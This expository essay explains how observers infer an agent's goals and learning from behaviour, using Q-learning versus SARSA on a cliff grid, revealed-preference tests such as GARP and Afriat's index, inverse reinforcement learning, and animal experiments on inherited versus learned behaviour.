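# Inferring what an agent has learned to optimise from what it does

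## Learned policies, executed policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Economics, psychology, biology and machine learning all face the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches an animal, person, robot or program and tries to work out what, if anything, its actions tend to maximise, and whether it learned to act that way. This is hard partly because behaviour can be optimal for some goal without being learned, if evolution or a programmer produced it. Agents also often fail to act on their learning, so their behaviour can be a poor guide to what they have learned.

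### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a driver on a motorway as another car tries to merge from the entry ramp. A *state* is the situation at one moment, in this case the positions and speeds of the two cars. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. A *reward function* gives a number for each state and action, representing whatever the agent pursues. Arora and Doshi suggest +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 for one that drives them further apart.

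A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might be to brake for merging cars nine times in ten and otherwise hold speed. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy from then on. Braking may bring no immediate reward but still have a high action value, because it makes a smooth merge likely a few seconds later. An *optimal policy* has an expected total reward at least as high as that of any other policy. For this driver, it is whatever pattern of braking and accelerating best matches the other car's speed. An agent that has the optimal action values needs no further planning, because it can act greedily, taking the action with the highest value in each state.

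*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In the motorway case, the input is a set of recorded drives and the output is an estimate of how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two motives that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for the method in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to supply machines with a reward function for tasks in which a designer would struggle to write one.

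IRL methods typically assume that the observed agent follows an optimal policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. Random error is not the only problem, because the policy an agent has learned can also differ from the one it executes. The *learned policy* is the best one according to the agent's acquired values and beliefs, whether or not the agent acts on it. The *executed policy* describes what the agent does, and it is the only one an observer sees directly.

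Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, formalise much the same distinction. They write π for the policy the agent has learned, which they call the virtual policy, and P(a | π, s) for the probability that action a occurs in state s given that policy. These probabilities make up the "empirical" policy. In the textbook case, P(a | π, s) = π(a | s), so the two policies are the same.

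The terms "learned policy" and "executed policy" sound similar to an older pair in reinforcement learning. The *target policy* is the one an algorithm learns about, and the *behaviour policy* is the one that generates its actions. These can differ in off-policy algorithms but are the same in on-policy ones. Even an on-policy agent's learned policy, however, can differ from its executed policy.

### Two agents beside a cliff

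The cliff-walking problem in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows the gap between learned and executed policies in a setting small enough to work through by calculation. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a ready-made version for testing learning programs, has a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start (S) and the goal (G) are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with ten squares of cliff (C) between them.

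```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The run ends only at the goal. The best possible return (the total reward over a run) is −13, as *QnRL* (2026) notes. To get it, the agent takes one step up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. Crossing one row higher takes 15 steps, and crossing along the top takes 17.

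Two agents learn this task with different algorithms but explore in the same way. On 90% of steps, each agent takes the action it currently values most. On the other 10%, it picks one of the four actions at random, which may be the same action, so each of the other three has a 2.5% chance of being chosen on any step. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a task with a small prize and a large one, where some randomness makes an agent more likely to discover the large prize instead of settling for the small one. But beside a cliff, a random move can send the agent over the edge.

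The algorithms differ in one term. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then adjusts its estimate of the action's value like this, where α is a small step size:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, drops the maximum and uses the action the agent really takes next:

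Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the agent is on the edge with six columns left to cross and makes no mistakes after its next move, moving right is worth −7, moving up or left is worth −9, and stepping down is worth −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for repeating the whole walk). Q-learning scores arrival on this square by the best of these, −7. SARSA scores it by the average over the moves the agent actually makes, which is 0.925 × (−7) + 0.05 × (−9) + 0.025 × (−113), or −9.75. SARSA therefore scores the square 2.75 points lower, and a similar penalty applies at every square along the edge. Moving the whole crossing up one row adds only two steps.

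The Q-learning agent learns the route along the edge, and the SARSA agent learns a longer one further from the drop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains this difference by noting that Q-learning converges to the optimal action values whatever policy generates its experience, while SARSA, if its exploration never fades, converges to the values of the exploring policy.

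Then the agents have to walk. Eleven squares on the edge route touch the cliff, counting the start, and the chance of getting past all of them without the fatal move is about 0.975 to the eleventh power, or 76%. Roughly one attempt in four ends in a fall. Following the move probabilities through the grid gives these approximate averages:

| | Q-learning agent | SARSA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route | along the edge, 13 steps | one or two rows higher, 15 or 17 steps |
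| Return with no random moves | −13 | −15 or −17 |
| Average return with 10% random moves | about −50 | about −21 or −22 |

The Q-learning agent has learned the optimal policy but scores far worse than the SARSA agent. Its suboptimality, the expected reward its executed policy loses relative to the optimal one, is about 37 points, compared with 8 or 9 for the SARSA agent. The ranking reverses when the random moves are switched off. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, researchers often train a Q-learning agent with exploration and evaluate it without. If exploration fades gradually during training, SARSA also converges to the optimal values, and both agents end up following the edge.

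### What an observer would conclude

Imagine an observer who knows the grid but neither the rewards nor the algorithms, and who sees only the trajectories.

The Q-learning agent walks right beside a cliff, falls about once for every three runs it completes, and then takes the same route again. An observer who assumes this behaviour is optimal has to conclude that the penalty for falling is small. The edge route is two steps shorter than the next row up but adds about a third of a fall per run, so it can be worthwhile only if the penalty for a fall is at most six or seven points, whereas the actual penalty is 100. An observer would also be wrong to conclude that the agent has learned nothing about the cliff, since its stored value for stepping off the edge is −113.

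The SARSA agent mostly stays away from the cliff edge, which is sensible because 10% of its moves are random and one could take it over the edge. An observer who treats the agent's route as optimal and the random moves as irrelevant will count two to four wasted steps per run, and will attribute them to a dislike of the squares beside the cliff or ignorance of the shorter path. Neither explanation fits the agent's reward function or its experience.

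Both agents received the same rewards, and the naive reading makes one reckless and the other timid.

More data would help an observer to some extent. Over many runs, the Q-learning agent steps off the edge 2.5% of the time and steps pointlessly backwards equally often, which looks more like noise than like indifference to falling. But that reading assumes that errors are equally likely whatever their consequences. Under softmax choice, a common alternative model in which errors are rarer the worse their consequences, equal rates would imply that the agent considers falling and stepping back equally bad. The same trajectories therefore support opposite conclusions about the reward, depending on how the observer assumes the agent turns values into actions.

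### Why the two policies come apart

Exploration is an easy cause to analyse because a programmer sets its rate. Langlois and Everitt's framework also covers defective or damaged actuators (the parts that move a robot), errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit limited hardware, and a supervisor who overrides the agent, as a driving instructor overrides a learner with dual controls. Gymnasium's grid has an optional slippery version in which the player sometimes slides at right angles to the intended direction. The ground causes the slip and the agent's choice was sound, but an observer who records only positions cannot tell a slip from a random choice.

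Animals and people can also fail to act on what they have learned for other reasons. A typist whose attention lapses may misspell a word she knows. A rat that has just eaten may lack the motivation to run to food whose location it has learned, a case that psychologists study as latent learning. A commuter may go to last year's office out of habit. Limited computation is a less obvious cause. A chess player may know the rules and want to win, but be unable to work out the best move in the time available, even though it follows from what she knows. Agents can also hold back deliberately, as a strong player does when letting a child win. This is hard for an observer to detect because the agent may choose mistakes that look like ordinary ones.

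A false belief moves the learned policy away from the optimal one, but the executed policy still matches the learned one. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed takes the long way round because that is the best route given what she believes. To someone watching the car, her detour looks the same as one caused by habit or a lapse, and it may look the same as one caused by restraint. These cases differ in what the driver would do if someone told her the bridge was open.

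### Three questions to keep apart

The question "Has this agent learned to optimise something?" combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the behaviour is optimal for anything, whether the agent learned it, and whether it shows everything the agent learned. A robot that follows hand-written instructions along the cliff edge, with no random moves, behaves optimally but has learned nothing. The Q-learning agent learned a great deal, but its average of −50 does not show how much.

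The first question is whether the behaviour is optimal, because testing this requires only a record of the agent's choices and a description of the alternatives. If no plausible reward function fits the behaviour better than chance, there may be little to explain. The next question is whether the agent learned the behaviour. Answering it requires a history, because a single snapshot of good performance looks the same whether training or design produced it. Learning also makes goals harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or suboptimal people assumes their policy is fixed over time, whereas the policy of someone who is still learning changes.

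The last question is whether the behaviour shows everything the agent learned. It comes last because answering it usually requires an intervention, in which the observer changes the conditions and sees whether better behaviour appears. For example, when someone turns off the Q-learning agent's exploration, its return rises from about −50 to −13. The observer can safely infer a reward function from the trajectories only with some answer to all three questions, and even then the result depends on a model of how the agent turns its knowledge into action.

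## Testing whether the behaviour is consistent with optimising anything

Economists can check whether a record of choices could come from someone maximising something, without knowing what that something is. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how this idea became a practical test. Samuelson's "weak axiom" rules out direct reversals, in which the shopper picks x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Houthakker extended it in 1950 to longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Both assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Afriat showed how to run the test on a finite list of purchases.

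### Purchases that contradict each other

A *bundle* is a list of quantities. Bundle x is *revealed preferred* to bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if y cost less. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, the agent never bought y when x was cheaper.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 9 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys one unit of the first good and four of the second, written (1, 4). At prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 1). Each purchase uses the whole budget, but the other bundle would have cost only 6 each time. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (1, 4) over (4, 1), and the second reveals the opposite. An agent with a stable goal and a use for the leftover 3 would not make both purchases.

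An agent that buys (5, 2) at the first prices and (2, 5) at the second passes the test. It again spends 9 each time, but the other bundle would now have cost 12, so neither choice shows that it prefers one bundle to the other.

*Afriat's theorem* makes GARP more than a spot check for contradictions. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as an equivalence: purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. (A utility function gives each bundle a number, much as a reward function does for states and actions.) The proof shows how to build such a function. For each purchase t, with prices pᵗ and bundle xᵗ, the observer looks for a utility level uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

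uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

For the consistent agent, u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases satisfy the inequalities, and the resulting utility function is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 9 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 9. Both of its bundles have utility 0, and nothing it could afford on either occasion has higher utility. For the inconsistent agent, the two inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −3(λ¹ + λ²), which no positive λ¹ and λ² satisfy.

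The function built this way is one of many that fit the agent's choices. Passing the test means that the agent chose as if it were maximising something, but it may not contain anything resembling that function.

The test also assumes that more is better, or at least that for any bundle, some slightly different one is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a constant utility function explains every possible dataset, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may choose anything.

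### Measuring how far choices fall short

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single contradiction fails it. Afriat therefore proposed an index, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. The observer multiplies every budget by the same factor e, between 0 and 1, and counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 6 when the agent spent 9. When e falls to 6/9, neither preference is strict any longer, so the index is about 0.67.

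Economists often read the shortfall from 1 as the most the agent could be wasting, here a third of its budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, disputes that reading and shows that one agent can have less stable preferences than another and still get the higher score. The index is safer to use as a measure of how badly a record violates GARP than as a ranking of how rational agents are.

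Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal chances. The computer drew a new budget line for each decision, so the exchange rate between the accounts kept changing. At the end it picked one of the 25 rounds and paid 25 cents a point.

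The average index was 0.881. In the 2011 working-paper version, 22.8% of participants had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score of the person who handled a household's finances was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

A participant could score 1 without choosing sensibly. Someone who put every point into the first account, however expensive it was, would do so, because that maximises the points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so a participant who cared only about money had no reason to favour either. To test whether participants treated the accounts alike, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped, and ran the test on all 50 choices together.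 The average index fell to 0.733, and the share of participants with no violations fell from 22.8% to 2.0%. Most participants whose original choices were exactly consistent with maximising something were therefore not exactly consistent with maximising anything that treated the accounts alike.

### How often random choosers pass

A score of 0.881 means little without knowing what an agent with no goal would score. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposes simulating such an agent. The observer generates random choices from the same budgets and calculates the percentage of simulations that violate GARP, which is the *power* of the test.

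The two budget lines in the example cross at (3, 3). The choices contradict each other only if each bundle lies on the part of its own line that was affordable at the other prices, which is a third of the line in both cases. A random chooser therefore fails the test only one time in nine. Passing with (5, 2) and (2, 5) is thus hardly any evidence for a stable goal, although failing with (1, 4) and (4, 1) is good evidence against one.

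The test's power depends mainly on whether budgets cross, and where. If one budget is larger than another at every mix of goods, no choices from that pair can conflict. Market data often look like this, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly steady. Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, notes that the budgets crossed only once in a 41-year series of American consumption. Budgets also have to cross near the bundles that agents actually choose. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, give a two-budget example in which about 12% of uniformly random choosers fail. They then take choices that real participants might have made and assign them at random to imaginary people. With the same budgets, 25% of these imaginary people fail under one set of choices and none fail under another.

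Choi and colleagues' 25 budgets were much better at detecting random choice. All of their 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, with an average index of 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Andreoni and colleagues report a similar gap for an experiment on sharing money with a partner, in which 9% of participants violated GARP and about 75% of random choosers would have.

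The test can lose this power if the threshold is too lenient. Sippel generated random purchases for three sets of budgets, including two from experiments with many crossings, and found that almost 90% passed when the required index was 0.95 and more than 97% passed at 0.90. A threshold such as 0.95 can therefore be demanding with one set of budgets and nearly worthless with another, so an observer has to simulate random choosers on the budgets at hand. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) goes further, with a test that takes random behaviour as the starting hypothesis and accepts approximate maximisation only if the data reject that hypothesis.

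### The same test for a policy

Shopping decisions are separate, but the moves of an agent crossing a grid are not, because each determines which choices come next. The counterpart of GARP for such agents comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, and that rewards depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. It is then optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every other action a,

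(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state under the policy. Each row of the inequality requires that, in one state, the policy's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as the one action a leads to. In the derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for the current state cancels because it is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the value of the next state matters.

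The *feasible reward set* is the set of all reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal in the given environment. Take an agent that moves between two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. Its policy is to go to B and stay there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, being in B is worth 10R(B), and being in A is worth R(A) + 9R(B). The policy is optimal if being in B is worth at least as much as being in A, which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The feasible set is therefore every pair (R(A), R(B)) that satisfies this inequality, including (0, 1), (0, 1000) and (−100, −99).

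The feasible set also contains constant rewards such as (0, 0) and (5, 5). Under a constant reward, all states have the same value, so both sides of the comparison are equal and every policy passes. Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as a central difficulty, and they proposed choosing from the feasible set a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This helps an observer who has to pick one reward, but it doesn't make passing the test stronger evidence of optimisation, because a policy drawn at random would also have passed.

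Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constant-reward example has made people too pessimistic about inferring rewards. In the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that an agent maximises reward plus the randomness of its behaviour, an agent with a constant reward would act aimlessly, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against a constant reward. But this inference depends on assuming that the agent follows the maximum-entropy model, which the observer has to justify.

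### Variation that makes a pass informative

Excluding constant rewards, which corresponds to the economists' assumption that more is better, gives the test some power. The two-room agent has four deterministic policies. Going to B and staying there is optimal only if B is at least as good as A, and the reverse holds for going to A and staying there. Staying in whichever room it starts in, or switching rooms at every step, is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. If the observer assumes that the agent prefers one of the rooms, these last two policies fail, and a policy chosen at random from the four has an even chance of passing.

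Changing the environment while the goal stays the same gives a stronger test. Suppose each room has two levers, a left one that keeps the agent where it is and a right one that moves it to the other room. The agent pulls right in A and left in B, and ends up in B, which is optimal only if R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer then swaps what the levers do in both rooms. An agent that wants to be in B will now pull left in A and right in B. An agent with a fixed habit will pull the same levers as before and end up in A, which is optimal only if R(A) ≥ R(B). Only constant rewards satisfy both conditions, so the agent fails the test. An agent that picks levers at random for each room and each environment passes the first environment half the time and both environments one time in eight. If a third environment is added, with the levers swapped in only one room, it passes all three one time in 32.

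Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, describe a less artificial case. An agent can head for a reward of 1 nearby or a reward of 2 further away. If it is patient enough, it should go for the larger reward when the first move towards it always works, and settle for the smaller when that move rarely works. An agent that switches at about the failure rate where the smaller reward becomes the better choice gives much better evidence of optimising than one seen only where the move is reliable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a related result for agents whose choices include a controlled amount of randomness. Observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

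This test works only if the observer decides beforehand what the agent could plausibly care about. Suppose rewards can depend on lever pulls as well as rooms. The agent with the fixed habit now passes under both wirings, because it behaves optimally for a reward of 1 whenever it pulls right in A or left in B. A similar reward exists for any deterministic policy. More observations of this kind won't settle whether to call the result a strange goal or no goal, which is part of the wider ambiguity between rationality and reward.

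### When a true optimiser fails

More crossings and more environments make it harder for a random agent to pass, but they also give a purposeful agent more chances to slip. For example, a shopper who cares only about the first good might have 9 to spend on each of two occasions. At prices (1, 2), she means to buy (9, 0) but presses the wrong key and gets (0, 4.5). At prices (2, 1), she correctly buys (4.5, 0). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 4.5, half of what she spent, so she violates GARP and her index is 0.5. That is lower than the average random chooser scored in the Dutch experiment. More correct purchases cannot raise her index, because it depends only on the worst contradiction. Houtman and Maks's measure instead uses the largest set of choices that are consistent with one another. For this shopper, that set would leave out one purchase, however many she made.

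Choi and colleagues list other causes of failure besides slips. People may use simple rules of thumb when working out the best option takes too much effort, or their preferences may shift with something the observer has not recorded. An agent that is still learning may fail for this last reason, since its values change between choices.

Almost everyone fails an exact test that is demanding enough. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, none of the participants satisfied GARP, but their median number of violations was 59, compared with about 4,570 for 25,000 simulated random choosers. Pass-or-fail results alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

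Ng and Russell's condition is just as strict. A policy that sometimes takes an action is optimal only if that action is as good as any other available. The Q-learning agent beside the cliff sometimes makes each of its four moves on every square, so its executed policy is optimal only for rewards that make all four moves equally good everywhere, even though its learned policy is optimal for the real reward. Researchers have since extended feasible sets to imperfect demonstrators by making further assumptions about the imperfections.

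Averaging is a simpler remedy if the agent repeats the same choice many times. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* applies GARP to worms feeding on two kinds of bacteria, with the relative abundance of the foods serving as prices. Averaged over all trials, the worms' choices on seven budget lines contained no violations, whether or not the worms had been trained on the foods.

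## Finding out whether optimal behaviour was learned

Even untrained worms passed the consistency test, so passing it is little evidence of learning. An agent has learned to optimise something if experiencing the consequences of its actions has moved its policy towards the optimal one. Several other processes can produce the same policy.

### Other routes to an optimal policy

Natural selection can build a good policy into an animal before it has any experience. For example, an animal picking berries finds less food the longer it stays at one bush, but loses time whenever it moves to the next. Under Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, it gets the most food per minute by leaving when its rate of intake falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time. If it gathers √t units of food in t minutes at a bush, it should stay at each bush for as long as the journey there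 took. An animal could inherit this rule because ancestors with worse rules left fewer offspring, and it would then forage optimally on its first day.

Markets select among firms in a similar way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving, although nobody chose the road for its petrol. Alchian argues that foresight and the desire for profit are enough to produce successful firms, but neither is necessary. He also notes that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. Market selection is therefore a reason to expect adequate behaviour, but optimal behaviour only where competition is fierce. The economist Sidney Winter added that when a firm succeeds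 by luck, it may not know what to repeat, and its rivals may not know what to copy.

Designers can also work out the optimal behaviour in advance. Chess programmers have built tables of perfect moves for endgames with few pieces by calculating backwards from checkmate. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays these endgames perfectly without ever having played a game. A navigation program instead calculates a route when someone requests it, and can find the fastest route through a town where it has never guided anyone.

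Imitation is harder to classify. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes Amazonian peoples who remove most of the cyanide from bitter manioc by grating, washing and resting it over several days before they eat it. The poison can act so slowly that a cook who skipped a step might not notice the harm for years. The cooks learned the procedure from their elders rather than from its effects on health.

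### Order from random choice

Constraints can make behaviour look purposeful even when agents choose at random. In 1962, Gary Becker made this argument about shoppers. Suppose many shoppers each have 12 to spend and split it at random between two goods. On average, they spend 6 on each good. If the first good costs 2, they buy an average of 3 units, and if its price rises to 3, they buy an average of 2. Demand falls as the price rises, as it would if the shoppers were weighing the good's price against its benefits.

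These averages are also what a shopper maximising x₁ × x₂ would buy, so they satisfy GARP perfectly. This weakens the evidence from the worms, whose averaged choices passed the test. Their result is evidence of a stable goal only if something else rules out random choice, such as averages far from the middle of each budget line.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any time. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* describes the rules: a trade takes place when a seller's ask is no higher than the best current bid, or a buyer's bid is no lower than the best current ask. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieve. Forbidding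 the programs to trade at a loss was enough to raise it to nearly 100%.

A market of four traders shows how this can happen. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply it at costs of 2 and 8. The largest possible gain is 8, from a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2. Suppose random pairs keep meeting, buyers bid anything from 0 up to their value, and sellers ask anything from their cost up to 10. The best pair trades first 60% of the time, because its range of acceptable prices is the widest. The other two traders then cannot trade without a loss, so the total gain is 8. The rest of the time, two less valuable trades produce a total gain of 6. Average efficiency is therefore 90%. If all four traders can name any price from 0 to 10, everyone eventually trades, so the total gain is always 6 and efficiency is always 75%.

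The rule against losses accounts for the whole improvement, although an observer who saw only the first market's results might credit the traders with skill. Gode and Sunder also attribute most of their markets' efficiency to the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

### The "as if" defence

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists need not care how optimal behaviour comes about. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he were solving the equations of motion, and leaves grow on a tree as if each were seeking the most sunlight. For Friedman, a model is good enough if it predicts the shots or the leaves correctly. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, interpret Alchian similarly. They say that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, but economists can model them as if they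 did because markets favour the firms that fit their environment.

This defence works as long as conditions resemble the ones that produced the behaviour. In the 1950s, the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught thousands of starlings migrating through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. Older birds corrected for the move and headed for their usual wintering grounds around the English Channel. Young birds on their first migration kept flying in the usual direction and ended up in southern France and Spain. Before the move, both groups had behaved as if they were steering for the same place. A model that assumed they were would have correctly predicted both groups' flights from the Netherlands, but would have been badly wrong about the young birds' flights from Switzerland.

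An observer can accept Friedman's argument if they only want to predict an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions, but to predict it in unfamiliar ones they need to know where the behaviour came from.

### Weighing learning against the alternatives

Evidence favours learning only to the extent that it is more likely if the agent learned than if it did not. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that learned and inherited behaviour are equally likely, and that either would be optimal 80% of the time in the agent's familiar environment. After seeing an optimal choice, the probability of learning is

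0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

The observation has changed nothing, and a thousand more like it would change nothing either.

Now the observer moves the agent to a new environment and gives it time to practise. If learned behaviour would be optimal there 80% of the time and inherited behaviour 10%, one optimal choice raises the probability of learning from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. A suboptimal choice lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 0.18. If the observer had initially thought inheritance nine times as likely as learning, the optimal choice would have raised the probability of learning from 0.1 to only 0.47.

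The figure of 0.89 also depends on considering only two explanations. An agent that plans from an accurate map might do as well in the new environment as one that learned there by trial and error. Suppose the observer starts by giving inheritance, trial and error, and planning equal probability, and planning also succeeds 80% of the time. After seeing the same optimal choice, the observer would then assign a probability of 0.47 each to trial and error and planning.

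The timing of success can separate these two. The table gives assumed chances of an optimal choice in the new environment:

| | Inherited rule | Trial and error | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After practice | 10% | 80% | 80% |

If the two attempts are otherwise independent, the probability that an agent fails at first and succeeds later is 0.09 under inheritance, 0.72 under trial and error and 0.16 under planning. Observing this pattern raises the probability of trial and error to 0.74. In practice, the observer would have to estimate rates like these from agents whose histories are known, and the conclusion is no more reliable than those estimates.

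### Varying what the agent has experienced

The most direct test is to raise an agent without the experience it would need to learn the behaviour. Andreas Helbig did this with blackcaps, small songbirds that migrate south-west from some parts of central Europe and south-east from others. He crossed birds from the two populations and raised the offspring by hand. In autumn, the young birds tried to fly in directions between those of their parents. They could not have learned this from older birds, and inheritance from both parents would predict intermediate directions.

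If the behaviour does not appear, the result is harder to interpret. The animal may have lacked experience it needed to learn the behaviour, or isolation may have damaged its senses or left it too frightened to perform.

Improvement over time is evidence of learning, but growth can also produce improvement. In 1956, Eckhard Hess fitted newly hatched chicks with goggles that shifted everything they saw to the right. The chicks pecked to the right of their target, and their pecks were widely scattered. A few days later, their pecks clustered much more tightly, but still to the right. An observer who measured only the scatter would have seen a typical learning curve, yet the chicks had not used their misses to correct their aim.

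A *yoked control* helps isolate the effect of an action's consequences. One animal earns food by performing the action, and a second receives food at the same moments whatever it does. Both grow older and get the same meals, so if only the first animal starts repeating the action, the link between action and food is probably responsible.

Experimenters need similar care when they change the environment, because inherited rules can be flexible. The animal born to stay at each bush for as long as the journey took will still stay for the best length of time if an experimenter moves the bushes further apart. To expose the rule, the experimenter has to change how quickly the bushes run out. If the food gathered in t minutes is the cube root of t instead of the square root, the best stay is only half the journey time. An animal that gradually shortens its visits is responding to what it finds,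 whereas one that still stays for the whole journey time is following a rule that suited the old bushes.

### Separating habits from goals

An agent that has clearly learned an action may have learned either that the action is worth taking or what the action produces. A Q-learning agent like the one beside the cliff stores a single value for each action. Another agent might store that pressing a lever yields a pellet and, separately, how much it values pellets. The two agents behave identically until the pellets become less rewarding.

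*Outcome devaluation* uses this difference. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group learned to avoid one kind. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to avoid the free ones.

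Withholding the pellets is essential because otherwise a rat acting on a stored value could have discovered during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, both groups had the same experience at the lever, so the difference must come from combining two things they had learned separately: which pellet the lever produced, and that this pellet was now bad. The free pellets show that the effect was not just general sickness or a dislike of the chamber.

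Adams found in 1982 that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing the lever after the pellets were devalued. Their behaviour had become a habit. Someone who watched only the test might mistake it for an inherited reflex, which would also be unaffected by the change in the pellets' value. The training history rules this out, because the rats had to learn to press the lever.

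Experiments on rearing and practice show whether experience shaped an action. Devaluation adds a test of whether the agent currently chooses that action for its outcome. A habit may have been optimal when the animal formed it, so an observer who infers a goal from it will recover what the animal used to want.

### Whether competence requires a model of the world

The rats with less training must have had some internal record of what the lever did. Several theorems are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, which would let an observer infer one from good performance alone.

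Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that sees the state S of a system and gives a response R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S, R and Z might be the weather, the heating level and the room temperature. The regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, making Z as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

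To prove this, Conant and Ashby suppose that a regulator varies its response in a given state, and that two of its responses lead to different outcomes. It could make Z more predictable by more often choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it is not optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random gains nothing, and a regulator that always used one of them would be simpler.

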